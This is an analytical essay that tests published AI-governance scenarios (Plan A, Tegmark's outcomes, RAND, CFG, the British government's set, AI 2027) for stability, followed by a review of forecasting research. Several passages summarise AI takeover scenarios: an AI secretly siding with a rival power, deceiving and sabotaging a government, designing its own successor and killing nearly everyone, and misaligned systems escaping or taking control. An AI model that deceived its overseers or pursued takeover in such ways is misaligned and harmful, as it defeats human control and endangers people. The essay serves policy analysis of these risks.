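Plan A says little about what governments should do when they disagree. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a method in 2031 that lets AI systems keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators consider the method safe, but American regulators don't. The American president and Xi argue, bargain and threaten each other until both agree to ban it.

The LessWrong critic thinks governments would hesitate to give a rival the power to harm their economies without first agreeing on how to settle disputes. The World Trade Organization, for example, was meant to settle trade disputes by rules rather than by the relative power of the countries involved. The critic suspects that Plan A lacks such a procedure because any that suited the United States would tend not to suit China.

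Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, replied that they had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better idea. He thinks public research and the threat of destruction would still be a great improvement on the present, even if governments handled each dispute as it came. He hopes governments would gradually hand disputes to experts with a more formal process. His reply is a reasonable argument that Plan A is better than no deal, but it doesn't show that the deal would last. Every serious disagreement would test again whether either side would carry out its threat.

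### The authors' odds

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compares Plan A with the alternatives in a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*. Hamamoto reports the supplement's estimates. The chance of adoption is given as the range of five authors' estimates, and the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is Lifland's own estimate, assuming governments or companies attempt the plan from early 2029.

| Plan | Chance of adoption | Chance of avoiding AI takeover |
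|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% |
| B: sabotage China's projects and use the lead for safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+: slow down through American regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| C: the leading company gives up part of its lead | 10–20% | 40% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. Kokotajlo soon changed his estimate of the chance of adoption, according to Lawfare's podcast page. The 80,000 Hours interview summary, also from July, gives a 5–20% chance for Plan A or something like it.

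According to Friedman, the authors also estimate a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, which leaves a 52% chance that it would not. If the chance of adoption is 3–15%, the chance that governments adopt the deal and it lasts ten years without serious impairment is about 1.6–8%. If the chance of adoption is 5–20%, the result is about 2.6–10%. These figures assume that the 48% is conditional on adoption, and that authors who disagree about the chance of adoption would agree about how long the deal would last.

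If the chance of failure is the same every year, a 48% chance of failure over ten years means a hazard rate of about 6.3% a year. A deal that started at the beginning of 2029 would have a 68% chance of lasting until 2035, when the pause begins, and a 49% chance of lasting until 2040. But the rate may change, so the table compares three possibilities that all give the deal a 52% chance of lasting ten years.

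| Yearly chance of failure | Still in place after 6 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% throughout | 68% | 52% | 27% |
| 10% for five years, then 2.5% | 58% | 52% | 40% |
| 2.5% for five years, then 10% | 79% | 52% | 18% |

Kokotajlo expects regulators to be most likely to approve a dangerous system early on, before they have much experience, which is a reason to expect the overall danger to fall. Davidson gives a reason to expect it to rise, which is that the temptation to cheat grows with the stock of compute. A change of government or a war over Taiwan could also end the deal at any time. Alexander notes that the START and New START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades before they lapsed, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

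The timing of a failure matters because a later one would set off a faster race. If the deal has a constant 6.3% chance of failing each year, it has a 23% chance of failing before 2033 and a 28% chance of failing between 2033 and 2040. An intelligence explosion in that second period would be at least 25 times faster than one without the deal.

Kokotajlo still thinks a broken deal would leave the world no worse off than no deal, because governments would probably destroy the new compute and scientists would understand AI better. Davidson thinks this depends partly on how dangerous the race would have been. Lifland gives a race at nearly full speed a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover. If that is right, and a deal that holds carries a 28% risk, then trying the deal carries a total risk of about 63% even if every breakdown ends in a takeover, so it is still worth trying. For someone who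 thinks racing carries a 10% risk and a lasting deal would cut it to 2%, the deal is worth trying only if the risk after a breakdown would be below about 19%.

### Would a near-total halt last longer?

Plan S is a near-total halt. Governments ban research into better AI algorithms and stop anyone from using existing chips for large training runs, though companies can keep running the AI systems they already have. AI 2040 presents Plan S sympathetically and says it might be better than Plan A. It favors Plan A mainly on the grounds that even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. But it also estimates that Plan A has a nearly even chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, so the two plans may not differ much in how long they would last.

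Plan S has simpler rules. Regulators don't have to judge whether each new system is safe, and it is easier to tell whether anyone is breaking a ban than whether a company's experiment has become too dangerous. With less progress in hardware and software, a cheat would also need longer to develop a dangerous system, which would give others more time to respond.

Plan A gives people more reason to keep the deal than Plan S does. Voters who receive a large dividend would have a lot to lose if the deal ended. Under Plan S, every government would forgo most of the benefits of better AI during the halt, and each new leader would have reason to question it. A secret project could also eventually catch up with everyone else during a halt, whereas under Plan A the public projects can move just fast enough to stay ahead. If a long halt did end, researchers would have made less progress on safety than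 under Plan A. Kokotajlo says evidence that governments could keep a deal for decades would be a strong argument for something much closer to Plan S.

### The path from late 2026

Kokotajlo thinks total research transparency is probably the least likely part of Plan A. He also thinks a major deal with China is unlikely, as is any rule that makes companies go much slower than they could. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises, and in about ten of them the players started from an informal agreement between the United States and China to try something like Plan A. Those games went much better on average. But they began after the two countries had decided to negotiate, so they aren't evidence of how likely that decision is.

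In about two games, the players left out research transparency and only limited how much compute companies could use. Researchers made little progress on safety, a new American government lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In three or four others, countries agreed to shut down AI development and rebuild it more safely, but only because a rogue AI was already loose on the internet. The sample is small, but it suggests that it may take a disaster to get countries to agree to a shutdown.

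Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had begun with American regulation, followed by an offer to China. The United States would be more credible at a summit if it had already regulated its own companies. Those companies would also slow down immediately instead of racing during the negotiations. China might catch up a little, but Chinese companies copy so much from American ones that they would probably slow down too. He proposes, among other measures, requiring leading companies to use at least 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving at most 20% for research and training.

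Verification need not delay the first step, because inspectors could already visit data centres and check that the chips were switched off, though this would be very expensive while it lasted. Kokotajlo estimates that a crash programme could have the new monitored data centres working in six to 18 months, and that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion. A government that paid for it now could avoid most of the later disruption.

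Some support for slowing down has come from the AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in September calling for a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). As in the stag hunt, these companies may well prefer a slower race if their rivals have to slow down too.

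But they want much less than Plan A. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called even this plan an attempt by companies to capture their regulators.

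After a summit in September, the United States also announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control. A working incident channel could help build the trust needed for a larger deal. In Plan A, though, the two governments have about three years from now to go from such statements to declaring their chips and letting in each other's inspectors.

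## The tests applied to five published scenario sets

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A to show how a deal might hold. Most other published scenarios have different aims, such as starting a debate or helping officials prepare. A scenario that fails a stability test may still serve its purpose, but people who adopt it as a goal need to know where it would break down.

### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

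In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve worlds that might follow the arrival of superintelligence, looking up to 10,000 years ahead. He wants readers to decide which future they would like, so he doesn't forecast which one will happen. But he does discuss whether several of them would last.

In the libertarian utopia, people and superintelligent machines live side by side and respect each other's property. Some land is for machines only, some is for people only, and the rest is mixed. One suggested reason for machines to keep to this arrangement is gratitude to the species that created them, but Tegmark warns against assuming that they would feel it. Without some other reason, the scenario fails the equilibrium and defection tests, because machines that wanted human land could take it and people would be too weak to punish them. It could still pass if machines feared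 the precedent, as Assadi argues, and saw people's property as relevant to their own.

Even law-abiding machines could end up with the land. Tegmark points out that they could persuade people to sell it, perhaps to pay for a sick child's treatment. If people sold 0.1% of their remaining land each year, they would have 37% of it left after 1,000 years and less than 0.01% after 10,000. A ban on sales would help only as long as the machines couldn't talk voters into repealing it.

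The egalitarian utopia comes from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna*. People have abolished private property, robots make whatever anyone needs, and everyone gets the same generous income. Nobody has built a superintelligence, although anyone who would gain from one is free to do so. Tegmark considers this world unstable in the long run because its technology keeps improving, and the novel doesn't explain why nobody uses it to build a superintelligence. The scenario can exist for a while, but it fails every test of what people would do next.

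Tegmark's gatekeeper is meant to fix that weakness. It is a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent anyone from building another, while interfering as little as possible. It watches for forbidden projects and discourages, distracts or sabotages the people behind them. Anyone who tried to cheat would almost certainly fail, so the arrangement passes the defection test, and it lasts as long as the gatekeeper keeps its goal. However, it may stall technology forever.

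This outcome would be hard to reach, because somebody would have to build the most powerful machine in the world and then ask it to do almost nothing. A government that feared its rivals' projects might do that, but it might also keep the machine for itself. The scenario doesn't explain how the outcome would come about, so readers can't test whether it is reachable.

In the "enslaved god" scenario, people confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth, for good or ill. Tegmark thinks several such machines under rival groups would probably not coexist for long. The group that believed its machine was stronger would be tempted to strike first, and the weaker group would be tempted to loosen its controls on its machine to win. He therefore concentrates on a world with only one such machine.

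That world still depends on the people in charge, and Tegmark describes several trade-offs they would face. A single leader can act quickly but may become corrupt or leave a bad successor. A closed group resists outside influence, including the machine's, but may fail to adapt. He notes that most organisations fall apart within years or decades, while the Catholic Church has lasted about two thousand years. To have an even chance of surviving 10,000 years, the period Tegmark uses, the group's annual risk of collapse would have to average about 1 in 14,000. Nobody has designed an institution with anything like that record, so the scenario fails the durability test over that period, though it might pass over fifty years.

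The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, also asked readers in an online poll what kind of future they wanted. The poll measured preference, so a reader could choose the egalitarian utopia without having any view on whether it would last a decade.

### RAND's eight outcomes

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight outcomes for American policymakers. The outcomes differ in whether many actors develop AGI or one actor leads, and in whether the result empowers the United States, empowers its adversaries, weakens both or halts AGI. The team chose outcomes for their impact rather than their probability and gave none of them a date. They revised the set after 26 interviews with specialists in AI and geopolitics.

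The RAND team drew on assumption-based planning, in which analysts list what a plan takes for granted and look for signs that an assumption is failing. The team therefore discusses the main assumptions behind each outcome. This is useful preparation for the consistency test but doesn't replace it, because listing assumptions doesn't show whether they are compatible.

In the "Corked Bottle", a decentralised case, an AI accident leads to a treaty that restricts AGI and lets inspectors monitor data centres. The United States and China both sign it and cheat. Pavel and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma that is stable for now but always close to mutual destruction. In doing so, they informally apply the equilibrium and defection tests, and the treaty fails both.

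The Corked Bottle is also misclassified. The RAND team places it among the outcomes in which AGI is halted before it exists and so has no effect on geopolitics, but in the story both countries keep funding AGI, and nations "cautiously deploy these technologies". A policymaker who picked it as the safe option would be choosing a slower, secret race.

Verification is also patchy, so each country looks for indirect signs of cheating, such as a burst of scientific breakthroughs or a change in economic growth. Those signs could take years to appear. In the earlier example where a new invention might make the treaty pointless, each side had only four years to detect cheating before it became worthwhile.

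In the "New '90s", a centralised case, the American government takes direct control of AGI because the technology favours attackers, for instance by finding security flaws more easily than it fixes them. Rivals build comparable systems more than a year later and take years longer to put them to use. By then the United States is too far ahead for anyone to challenge, so the end state passes the equilibrium and defection tests.

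But China has to let this happen. In another of the eight outcomes, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", a growing American lead frightens China into drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan, and the conflict could escalate out of control. The two stories begin similarly, and the report doesn't establish why China would wait in one and act in the other. By Powell's threshold, if the lead raised America's chance of winning a war from 50% to near certainty, China would have reason to fight unless war destroyed at least a third of what the two sides were dividing. The New '90s therefore fails the reachability test as written. A reader who expects a war between nuclear powers to destroy far more than a third could fairly disagree, and Pavel and colleagues mention China's nuclear weapons and trade ties as reasons for restraint.

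The name also suggests an overly favorable precedent. The United States had no equal in the 1990s because the Soviet Union had collapsed, largely from internal causes, so the United States didn't have to overtake a rival that expected to be overtaken.

### The Centre for Future Generations' ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote *The future of AI* in 2025 to help policymakers test their plans. It contains five scenarios with two endings each, and nine of the ten endings stop between 2028 and 2032. CFG built the scenarios from nine yes-or-no factors, which give 512 combinations, and discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It gives no probabilities.

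CFG applied those three criteria together, so a combination missing from its set isn't necessarily impossible. For example, it left out worlds with powerful open-weight models (models anyone can download) and no large-scale misuse. It did so because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought such worlds unlikely. Someone who read the set as a list of all consistent futures would wrongly conclude that open models always lead to disaster.

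One of CFG's consistency rules relies on two conflicting meanings of a "narrow" lead. CFG discards worlds with no treaty in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else and the United States has a narrow lead over China. This removes 64 of the 512 combinations. In the list of factors, a narrow lead means less than a year, and the rule mostly makes sense. In the explanation of the rule, it means at least a year, which makes the two conditions compatible.

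Another rule excludes any arms race in which AI doesn't greatly speed up AI research, on the grounds that governments wouldn't care enough. That removes 128 combinations. But in CFG's own arms race story, the American government starts its secret project after seeing AI's hacking abilities, about a year before AI transforms research. AI's abilities in hacking and weapons might well be enough to start a race on their own.

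Most of the stories are more careful about motives than these rules suggest, partly because CFG wrote them year by year and asked 20 experts to criticise them. CFG first assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but the experts thought states might settle into a long, tense standoff, so it wrote an ending for each.

In "Multipolar world", the United States and China agree to pause some military AI programmes after a nuclear crisis over Taiwan in 2028. Neither can be sure that the other has no hidden data centres. Each occasionally accuses the other of cheating, and cyberattacks and threats follow, but neither will start a war over evidence it can't check. The scenario passes the equilibrium test because both sides fear war and so have a reason to keep the peace. It fails the defection test because a side that cheated carefully would probably get away with it.

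CFG suggests that two more years without war might be enough to replace existing chips with ones that record and restrict training, but its story ends before those two years are over. If a crisis came three times a year and each had a 5% chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war for two years would be about 74%.

"Unstable pause" describes an agreement that holds at first and then breaks down. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, though both may continue to develop them in secret. A public release is easy to detect, and both governments fear what terrorists could do with the models, so the deal passes the equilibrium and defection tests at first. By 2031 one American company can run tens of thousands of AI scientists, each thinking at roughly fifty times human speed. Its chief executive tells a new president that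 the deal is slowing growth and causing the country to lose its lead over China. The president approves a twelve-month pilot in secure government data centres, and China copies it within days. Both governments call the pilots confidence-building measures, but their generals treat them as a race.

This is the best durability test in the five sets. The gain from loosening the agreement grows each year until a new leader finds a respectable way to do so, without a dramatic breach. The agreement restricts public release, which the two countries can verify, but not the internal development that is changing their incentives.

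The more hopeful ending, "Licensed utopia", starts from the same deal. Researchers learn to detect whether an AI is being deceptive, and in 2031 the United States, China, the European Union and dozens of other countries create a licensing system for advanced AI. Companies may build models up to a limit that member countries review each year and can raise by a supermajority. The companies accept inspections and pay a 25% tax, which the members share out according to population and development needs.

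The yearly review gives this treaty a procedure for changing the rules, which Plan A lacks. CFG also subjects the treaty to a shock, when a country outside it tries to steal a model in 2032. The theft fails, but two blackmailed researchers give away important ideas. The members respond by suspending new licences and tightening security. The treaty survives, but it is only about a year old when the story ends.

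Its weakest point is the tax. If American companies earn 60% of the licensed profits, the tax falls on those profits, and the United States gets 5% of the tax revenue, it would hand over about 23% of its companies' profits to other countries every year. It might accept this for the sake of safety and access to foreign markets, but the story goes from a year of debate to a signature with no comparison of the payments and the benefits. Readers therefore can't tell whether the United States would sign the agreement or stay in it.

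"The cognitive revolution", which ends the take-off scenario, has a clearer gap. For several years, companies that are quick to adopt AI outpace their rivals, and rogue AI systems compete for computing power. Then, in 2032, humanity agrees to slow down and reflect on what kind of future it wants. CFG explains why people might want a pause, but not why the fastest companies or the rogue systems would join it.

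### The British government's scenarios for 2030

In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) updates a set of scenarios it developed in 2023. Civil servants use them to check how a policy would perform in different futures. For the first set, experts combined five factors into 32 possibilities, eliminated the incoherent ones, which left 13, and voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new edition has six factors, including separate ones for how widely people use AI and how many jobs it replaces.

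GO-Science designed the scenarios to be coherent and to contrast with one another. It left out any action by the British government so that departments could add their own policies and see what changed. This omission suits that purpose, but it makes the equilibrium test impossible to apply. In "Transformation Economy", unemployment in Britain reaches recession levels and AI becomes the decisive political issue, yet the government does nothing. A real government would respond, and GO-Science doesn't suggest otherwise.

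"Augmented Growth" is the scenario people are most likely to adopt as a goal. In it, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people still check and direct its work, unemployment stays steady, and allied countries share safety standards. AI has the same capability score in "Transformation Economy", where companies replace large numbers of office workers. The outcome for workers therefore depends on what keeps people involved.

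GO-Science attributes the limits on full automation to law, social expectations and a shortage of computing power. A company saves money by removing its human reviewers, so without a law against it, competitors would be under pressure to do the same. More data centres would ease the shortage that makes full automation expensive. In a short outlook to 2040, GO-Science accepts that AI may stop complementing human workers, and that dangerous systems could spread because global enforcement remains difficult. In the scenario, some countries already appear to be evading the safety standards in 2030, but nobody can confirm it.

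These are good reasons to doubt that Augmented Growth would last, but they don't mean it fails the test. GO-Science describes a single year in detail and says the world could move from one scenario to another. A department could reasonably use Augmented Growth to plan for 2030 while treating it as a stage on the way to Transformation Economy.

"Slow Burn" depends less on anyone choosing not to build more dangerous AI, because technical limits and scarce data and computing power slow progress after 2028. Its obvious weakness, which GO-Science's outlook identifies, is that a new kind of AI could restart progress and catch institutions off guard.

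### AI 2027's two endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy in AI 2027 and say that it isn't a recommendation. They started in 2025 and wrote forwards, drawing on tabletop exercises, so they ran informal versions of the equilibrium and reachability tests. The scenario has two endings, and both follow the discovery in late 2027 that a leading American company's best AI system may be working against its makers.

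In the "slowdown" ending, a committee of company leaders and government officials decides to shut that system down. The company builds new systems whose reasoning people can follow, and the government gives it much of its American rivals' computing power. By 2028 both the United States and China have superintelligence. The American system does what its overseers want, but the Chinese one has goals of its own.

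The two AI systems then help negotiate a treaty. To enforce it, both countries gradually replace their chips with tamper-evident ones that run only AI systems built to follow the treaty. Once they have replaced every chip, neither country has the hardware to break the agreement. This is a much stronger safeguard than inspection, and the treaty passes the defection test if the chips work as promised.

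China's government, however, doesn't know what it has signed, because its AI has secretly sided with the Americans in return for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030, Chinese protesters demand democracy, and the AI sabotages the government's attempts to stop them. A bloodless coup and elections follow, and countries join a world government that the United States largely controls.

The treaty holds because two machines have made a bargain, while China, one of the signatories, is being deceived. The scenario fails the equilibrium test here because China's leaders would have done better to refuse the new chips. A reader who judges each party only by what it knows could pass it, but the treaty could still collapse if a single loyal engineer discovered the deception before the last chips were installed.

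The treaty also fails the durability test as an agreement between two powers, because one of the governments falls about two years later. The American-led world that replaces it may last much longer, but other parties could upset it. The committee that directs the American superintelligence has only a handful of members, and a majority could use the system to exclude the rest and rule alone. The scenario raises the question of whether the committee now governs the world. China's former AI faces a commitment problem, since it gave up its power first and must rely on the Americans to deliver its share. If the American system's training was less successful than its overseers believe, nobody else is strong enough to correct the system.

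In the "race" ending, the committee keeps the suspect system running because China is close behind. The system designs a successor to serve its own aims, and people come to depend on the successor. The American and Chinese systems later agree on a joint replacement, with hardware that can run nothing else, and governments celebrate the agreement as a peace treaty. In 2030 the new system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

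That world passes every test. Each side had reason to keep racing, the machines had reason to merge rather than fight, and nobody is left who could challenge the result. In CFG's "Loss of control" ending, AI systems with conflicting goals similarly build a common successor whose goals are a weighted compromise between theirs. It still rules in 2196, when 220 million people live in comfortable enclaves they are not allowed to leave.

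### Results of the tests

The table applies each test to each scenario as published. An asterisk means the scenario's authors ran the test themselves, at least informally.

| Scenario | Consistency | Equilibrium | Defection | Durability | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark: libertarian utopia | Passed | Failed* | Failed | Failed* | Not testable |
| Tegmark: egalitarian utopia | Passed | Failed | Failed | Failed* | Not testable |
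| Tegmark: gatekeeper | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed* | Not testable |
| Tegmark: enslaved god | Passed | Not testable | Not testable | Failed* | Not testable |
| RAND: New '90s | Passed | Passed | Passed | Not testable | Failed |
| RAND: Corked Bottle | Failed | Failed* | Failed* | Not testable | Passed |
| CFG: Multipolar world | Passed* | Passed* | Failed | Not testable | Passed* |
| CFG: Unstable pause | Passed* | Passed | Passed | Failed* | Passed* |
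| CFG: Licensed utopia | Passed* | Not testable | Not testable | Not testable* | Not testable* |
| GO-Science: Augmented Growth | Passed* | Not testable | Not testable | Not testable* | Not testable |
| AI 2027: slowdown | Passed | Failed* | Passed | Failed | Passed* |
| AI 2027: race | Passed | Passed* | Passed | Passed | Passed* |

Some of these judgements are generous. The gatekeeper passes the durability test only because Tegmark stipulates that its goal never changes, and Finnveden and colleagues were less sure that an AI's goals would stay fixed as it learned. The Corked Bottle passes the reachability test because a frightening accident gives both countries a reason to sign, and they give up little by signing if they intend to cheat.

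The equilibrium of the enslaved god scenario is harder to judge. Each person in charge might gain by seizing sole control, and the machine might gain by escaping. Whether either could succeed depends on safeguards that Tegmark doesn't specify, so any verdict would have to assume a design for them.

Scenario makers skip the defection test most often. Only the RAND team comes close to applying it, by calling the Corked Bottle a prisoner's dilemma, but the team assigns no payoffs. Adding them would not have been difficult, since Root later assigned payoffs to the race itself in a separate RAND paper. The makers discuss durability more often, but none of the five sets gives a yearly chance that an arrangement will fail. Tegmark's and GO-Science's sets don't trace the steps that lead to a scenario in enough detail to show who would take each one and why.

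Scenarios in which several powers share control tend to fail the equilibrium or defection test, usually because no power can verify what the others are doing. A deal that passes both tests at first can still fail later, as in Unstable pause, because AI keeps raising the reward for breaking it. The two scenarios that pass the durability test each have a single machine that nobody can challenge. One of them leaves people alive and free within limits, but there is no explanation of how to reach it.

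The five sets aren't independent evidence for this pattern. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland advised CFG. So did Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank for his support. Pavel and colleagues also cite AI 2027. If these people share a mistaken belief, for instance that governments can never verify what happens inside a data centre, the same kind of scenario would fail in several sets.

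## What older forecasting research shows about scenario practices

AI scenario writers use methods that predate their subject by decades. Psychologists and political scientists have tested these methods on strikes, treaties, takeovers and civil wars by comparing the resulting forecasts with what happened.

### Imagining several futures

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from some 280 political and economic experts. He called some of them hedgehogs, because they explained most events with one big idea, and others foxes, because they drew on many ideas and trusted none completely. Foxes forecast better and, according to Jason Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, also learned more from their mistakes. When events surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

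This open-mindedness became a weakness in scenario exercises. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked experts about the futures of Japan and of Canada, where Quebec might secede. They first gave probabilities for a few broad outcomes, then imagined more specific ways each could come about and judged how likely those were. The probabilities of outcomes that exclude one another can't add up to more than one, but the experts' totals did. Foxes who knew the country well were the most affected, because they could find a plausible story for almost any outcome. Hedgehogs tended to reject stories that didn't fit their big idea.

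The exercises didn't improve the experts' accuracy either. Foxes gave too much weight to dramatic changes, most of which never happened.

The same thing can easily happen to someone who judges a treaty. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 60% chance of lasting ten years, which leaves 40% for failure. A colleague asks her how likely it is to fail because of a secret training run (she says 20%), a hostile new president (20%), a third power catching up (15%) or a false alarm (15%). Those answers add up to 70%, which brings her total to 130% when added to the original 60%. If she scales everything down proportionally to total 100%, her estimate that the treaty will last falls to 46%, although she has learned nothing new about it. If her colleague had asked about four ways the treaty might last, that estimate would probably have risen.

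Testing for stability mostly means listing ways an arrangement could fail, which can make it look more fragile than it is. But listing more of them may also correct the forecaster's estimate if she had overlooked something, such as third powers. To find out which is happening, she can estimate the overall probability of failure first, then the probability of each way to fail, and explain any gap between the overall estimate and the parts.

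Training seems to help with this. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team that Tetlock co-led, taught some of its volunteers to develop scenarios and others to reason about probabilities. According to Jason Collins's *Better forecasting*, the training took less than an hour a year, and the scenario course taught that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. In the first year, both groups forecast better than untrained volunteers, and the group trained in probability did best.

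Many scenario planners would say that accuracy is the wrong standard. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* (fp21) separates forecasting from foresight, which uses possible futures to improve planning in the present. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) defends considering what is possible when nobody can estimate what is probable. It cites Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which showed that American hospitals had no spare capacity and that federal and state governments would clash. Those lessons were useful whether or not a smallpox attack ever happened.

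But preparation also depends on probabilities, because nobody can prepare equally for everything. Montgomery and Nelson report that in 1960, 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. Planning for that attack favoured keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes, which made an accidental war more likely.

The defence applies to scenario sets meant to test policies, such as the British government's, but not to a claim that some arrangement would last thirty years, because that is a forecast.

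### Acting out a conflict

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tested whether people predict the decisions made in a conflict better by acting it out. It used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. For each conflict, everyone received the same description and chose from the same list of possible decisions. Game theorists were right in 37% of their 99 forecasts. People using only their own judgement, mostly students, were right in 28% of 207. Other participants, also mostly students, played the parties and negotiated for up to about an hour, and their 158 decisions matched the real one 64% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 27% of the time.

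In a role-play of a hospital pay dispute, for example, two players were managers, two were union negotiators and one was a mediator. The players had no special equipment, and most groups had no experience of labour disputes. Even so, 18 of the 22 groups reached the same agreement as the real negotiators.

Some commentators suggested that game theory might work better on other kinds of conflict. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had chosen to forecast. He also dropped a case in which the parties never met. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the remaining eight conflicts.

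| Conflict | Random guess | Students' own judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
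| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-players did best in all eight conflicts. Their most common decision matched the real one in seven, while the game theorists' most common forecast was right in three. Few people seem to have expected this. Green and a colleague asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts to guess the results, and their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

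The comparison was less fair to game theory than it looks. Green wrote to 558 game theorists, and only 21 sent forecasts for the first study. They were unpaid, spent about 40 minutes on each conflict and don't seem to have built formal models. Five economics students rated how far each answer applied game theory, and the average was 2.2 out of 10. The studies therefore show that game theorists' judgement was no better than students', but not that a carefully built model would fail.

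In *Assessing Game Theory*, Scott Armstrong (2002) argued that the biases in the first study favoured game theory, and that role-playing's real advantage was probably larger. But Armstrong wasn't neutral, since he had run much of the earlier role-play research, which supplied four of the first six conflicts. Green (2002) replied to the commentators in *Embroiled in a conflict*, maintaining that role-playing was still the better choice.

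In the case that Green dropped, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a harmful product, and the consumers it had harmed were not present. Game theorists predicted the decision 84% of the time and role-players 76%. This suggests that when self-interested people decide without facing the other side, working out their incentives may be enough to predict what they will do. A company considering a secret training run is in much the same position, so the defection test may be better suited to that decision than to a negotiation.

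Green accepts that eight conflicts are a small sample and that he can't show they are typical. Researchers wrote most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended, when they knew which decision had to be on the list. Only one of the eight conflicts was between governments. Each forecast concerned a single decision, whereas an AI tabletop exercise covers years of decisions. If role-players had a 62% chance of forecasting each decision correctly, independently of the others, they would forecast five in a row correctly about 9% of the time.

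### Looking for similar cases

People also forecast by comparing a situation with earlier ones, but they often stop at the first comparison that comes to mind. In a method called structured analogies, experts list several similar cases, rate how similar each one is, and match its outcome to a possible decision in the situation being forecast. Someone else then derives the forecast from their answers, so the experts can't adjust it to suit their hunches.

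Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested the method on eight conflicts. Experts who used no method were right 32% of the time, and those who used structured analogies were right 46%. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together made no difference to accuracy.

That last group did about as well as the role-players, and it may be easier to assemble for parts of an AI scenario. It could include people who have inspected missile sites or negotiated over chemical weapons, even though nobody has negotiated an AGI treaty. They could say how a government is likely to respond when inspectors ask to see a building it wants to keep closed. They could say much less about whether a state would respect a rival's property once machines did all the work, because no past case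 closely resembles that situation.

The choice of cases can also decide the answer. Green and Armstrong later applied the method to what they called "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general approach but found its execution "disturbingly flawed". Calling the subject an alarm leads people to think of other alarms, and the ones they remember as alarms are often those that proved false. Someone who called AGI "a new weapon" would find different precedents from someone who called it "a new source of energy", and might reach the opposite conclusion about whether states would share it.

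### Models of bargaining

Unlike Green's game theorists, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has built a formal model that forecasts political decisions. Experts specify which parties matter, where each party's preferred outcome falls on a single scale, how much influence each has and how much each cares. For every pair of parties, the model estimates whether one would gain by challenging the other. Parties that expect to lose make concessions, and the calculation repeats until the positions stop changing or the analyst ends it.

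The CIA used the model on questions such as whether the Italian government would fall over wages and who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran. Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, assessed the results in 1995. *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) reports that Feder found both the model and the experts who supplied its data got the general direction right about 90% of the time. But the model was exactly right about 60% of the time, twice as often as the experts, and it was right when the two disagreed.

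Tetlock doubted that these numbers meant much. A forecaster who says every day that it won't rain in Phoenix will usually be right, and one who always predicts war will never miss a war. So a hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the questions were and how many false alarms the method raised. Tetlock added that beating individual experts isn't impressive, since an average of their forecasts usually does that too. Green had read Feder's results as a draw, because the model and the experts both scored 90%.

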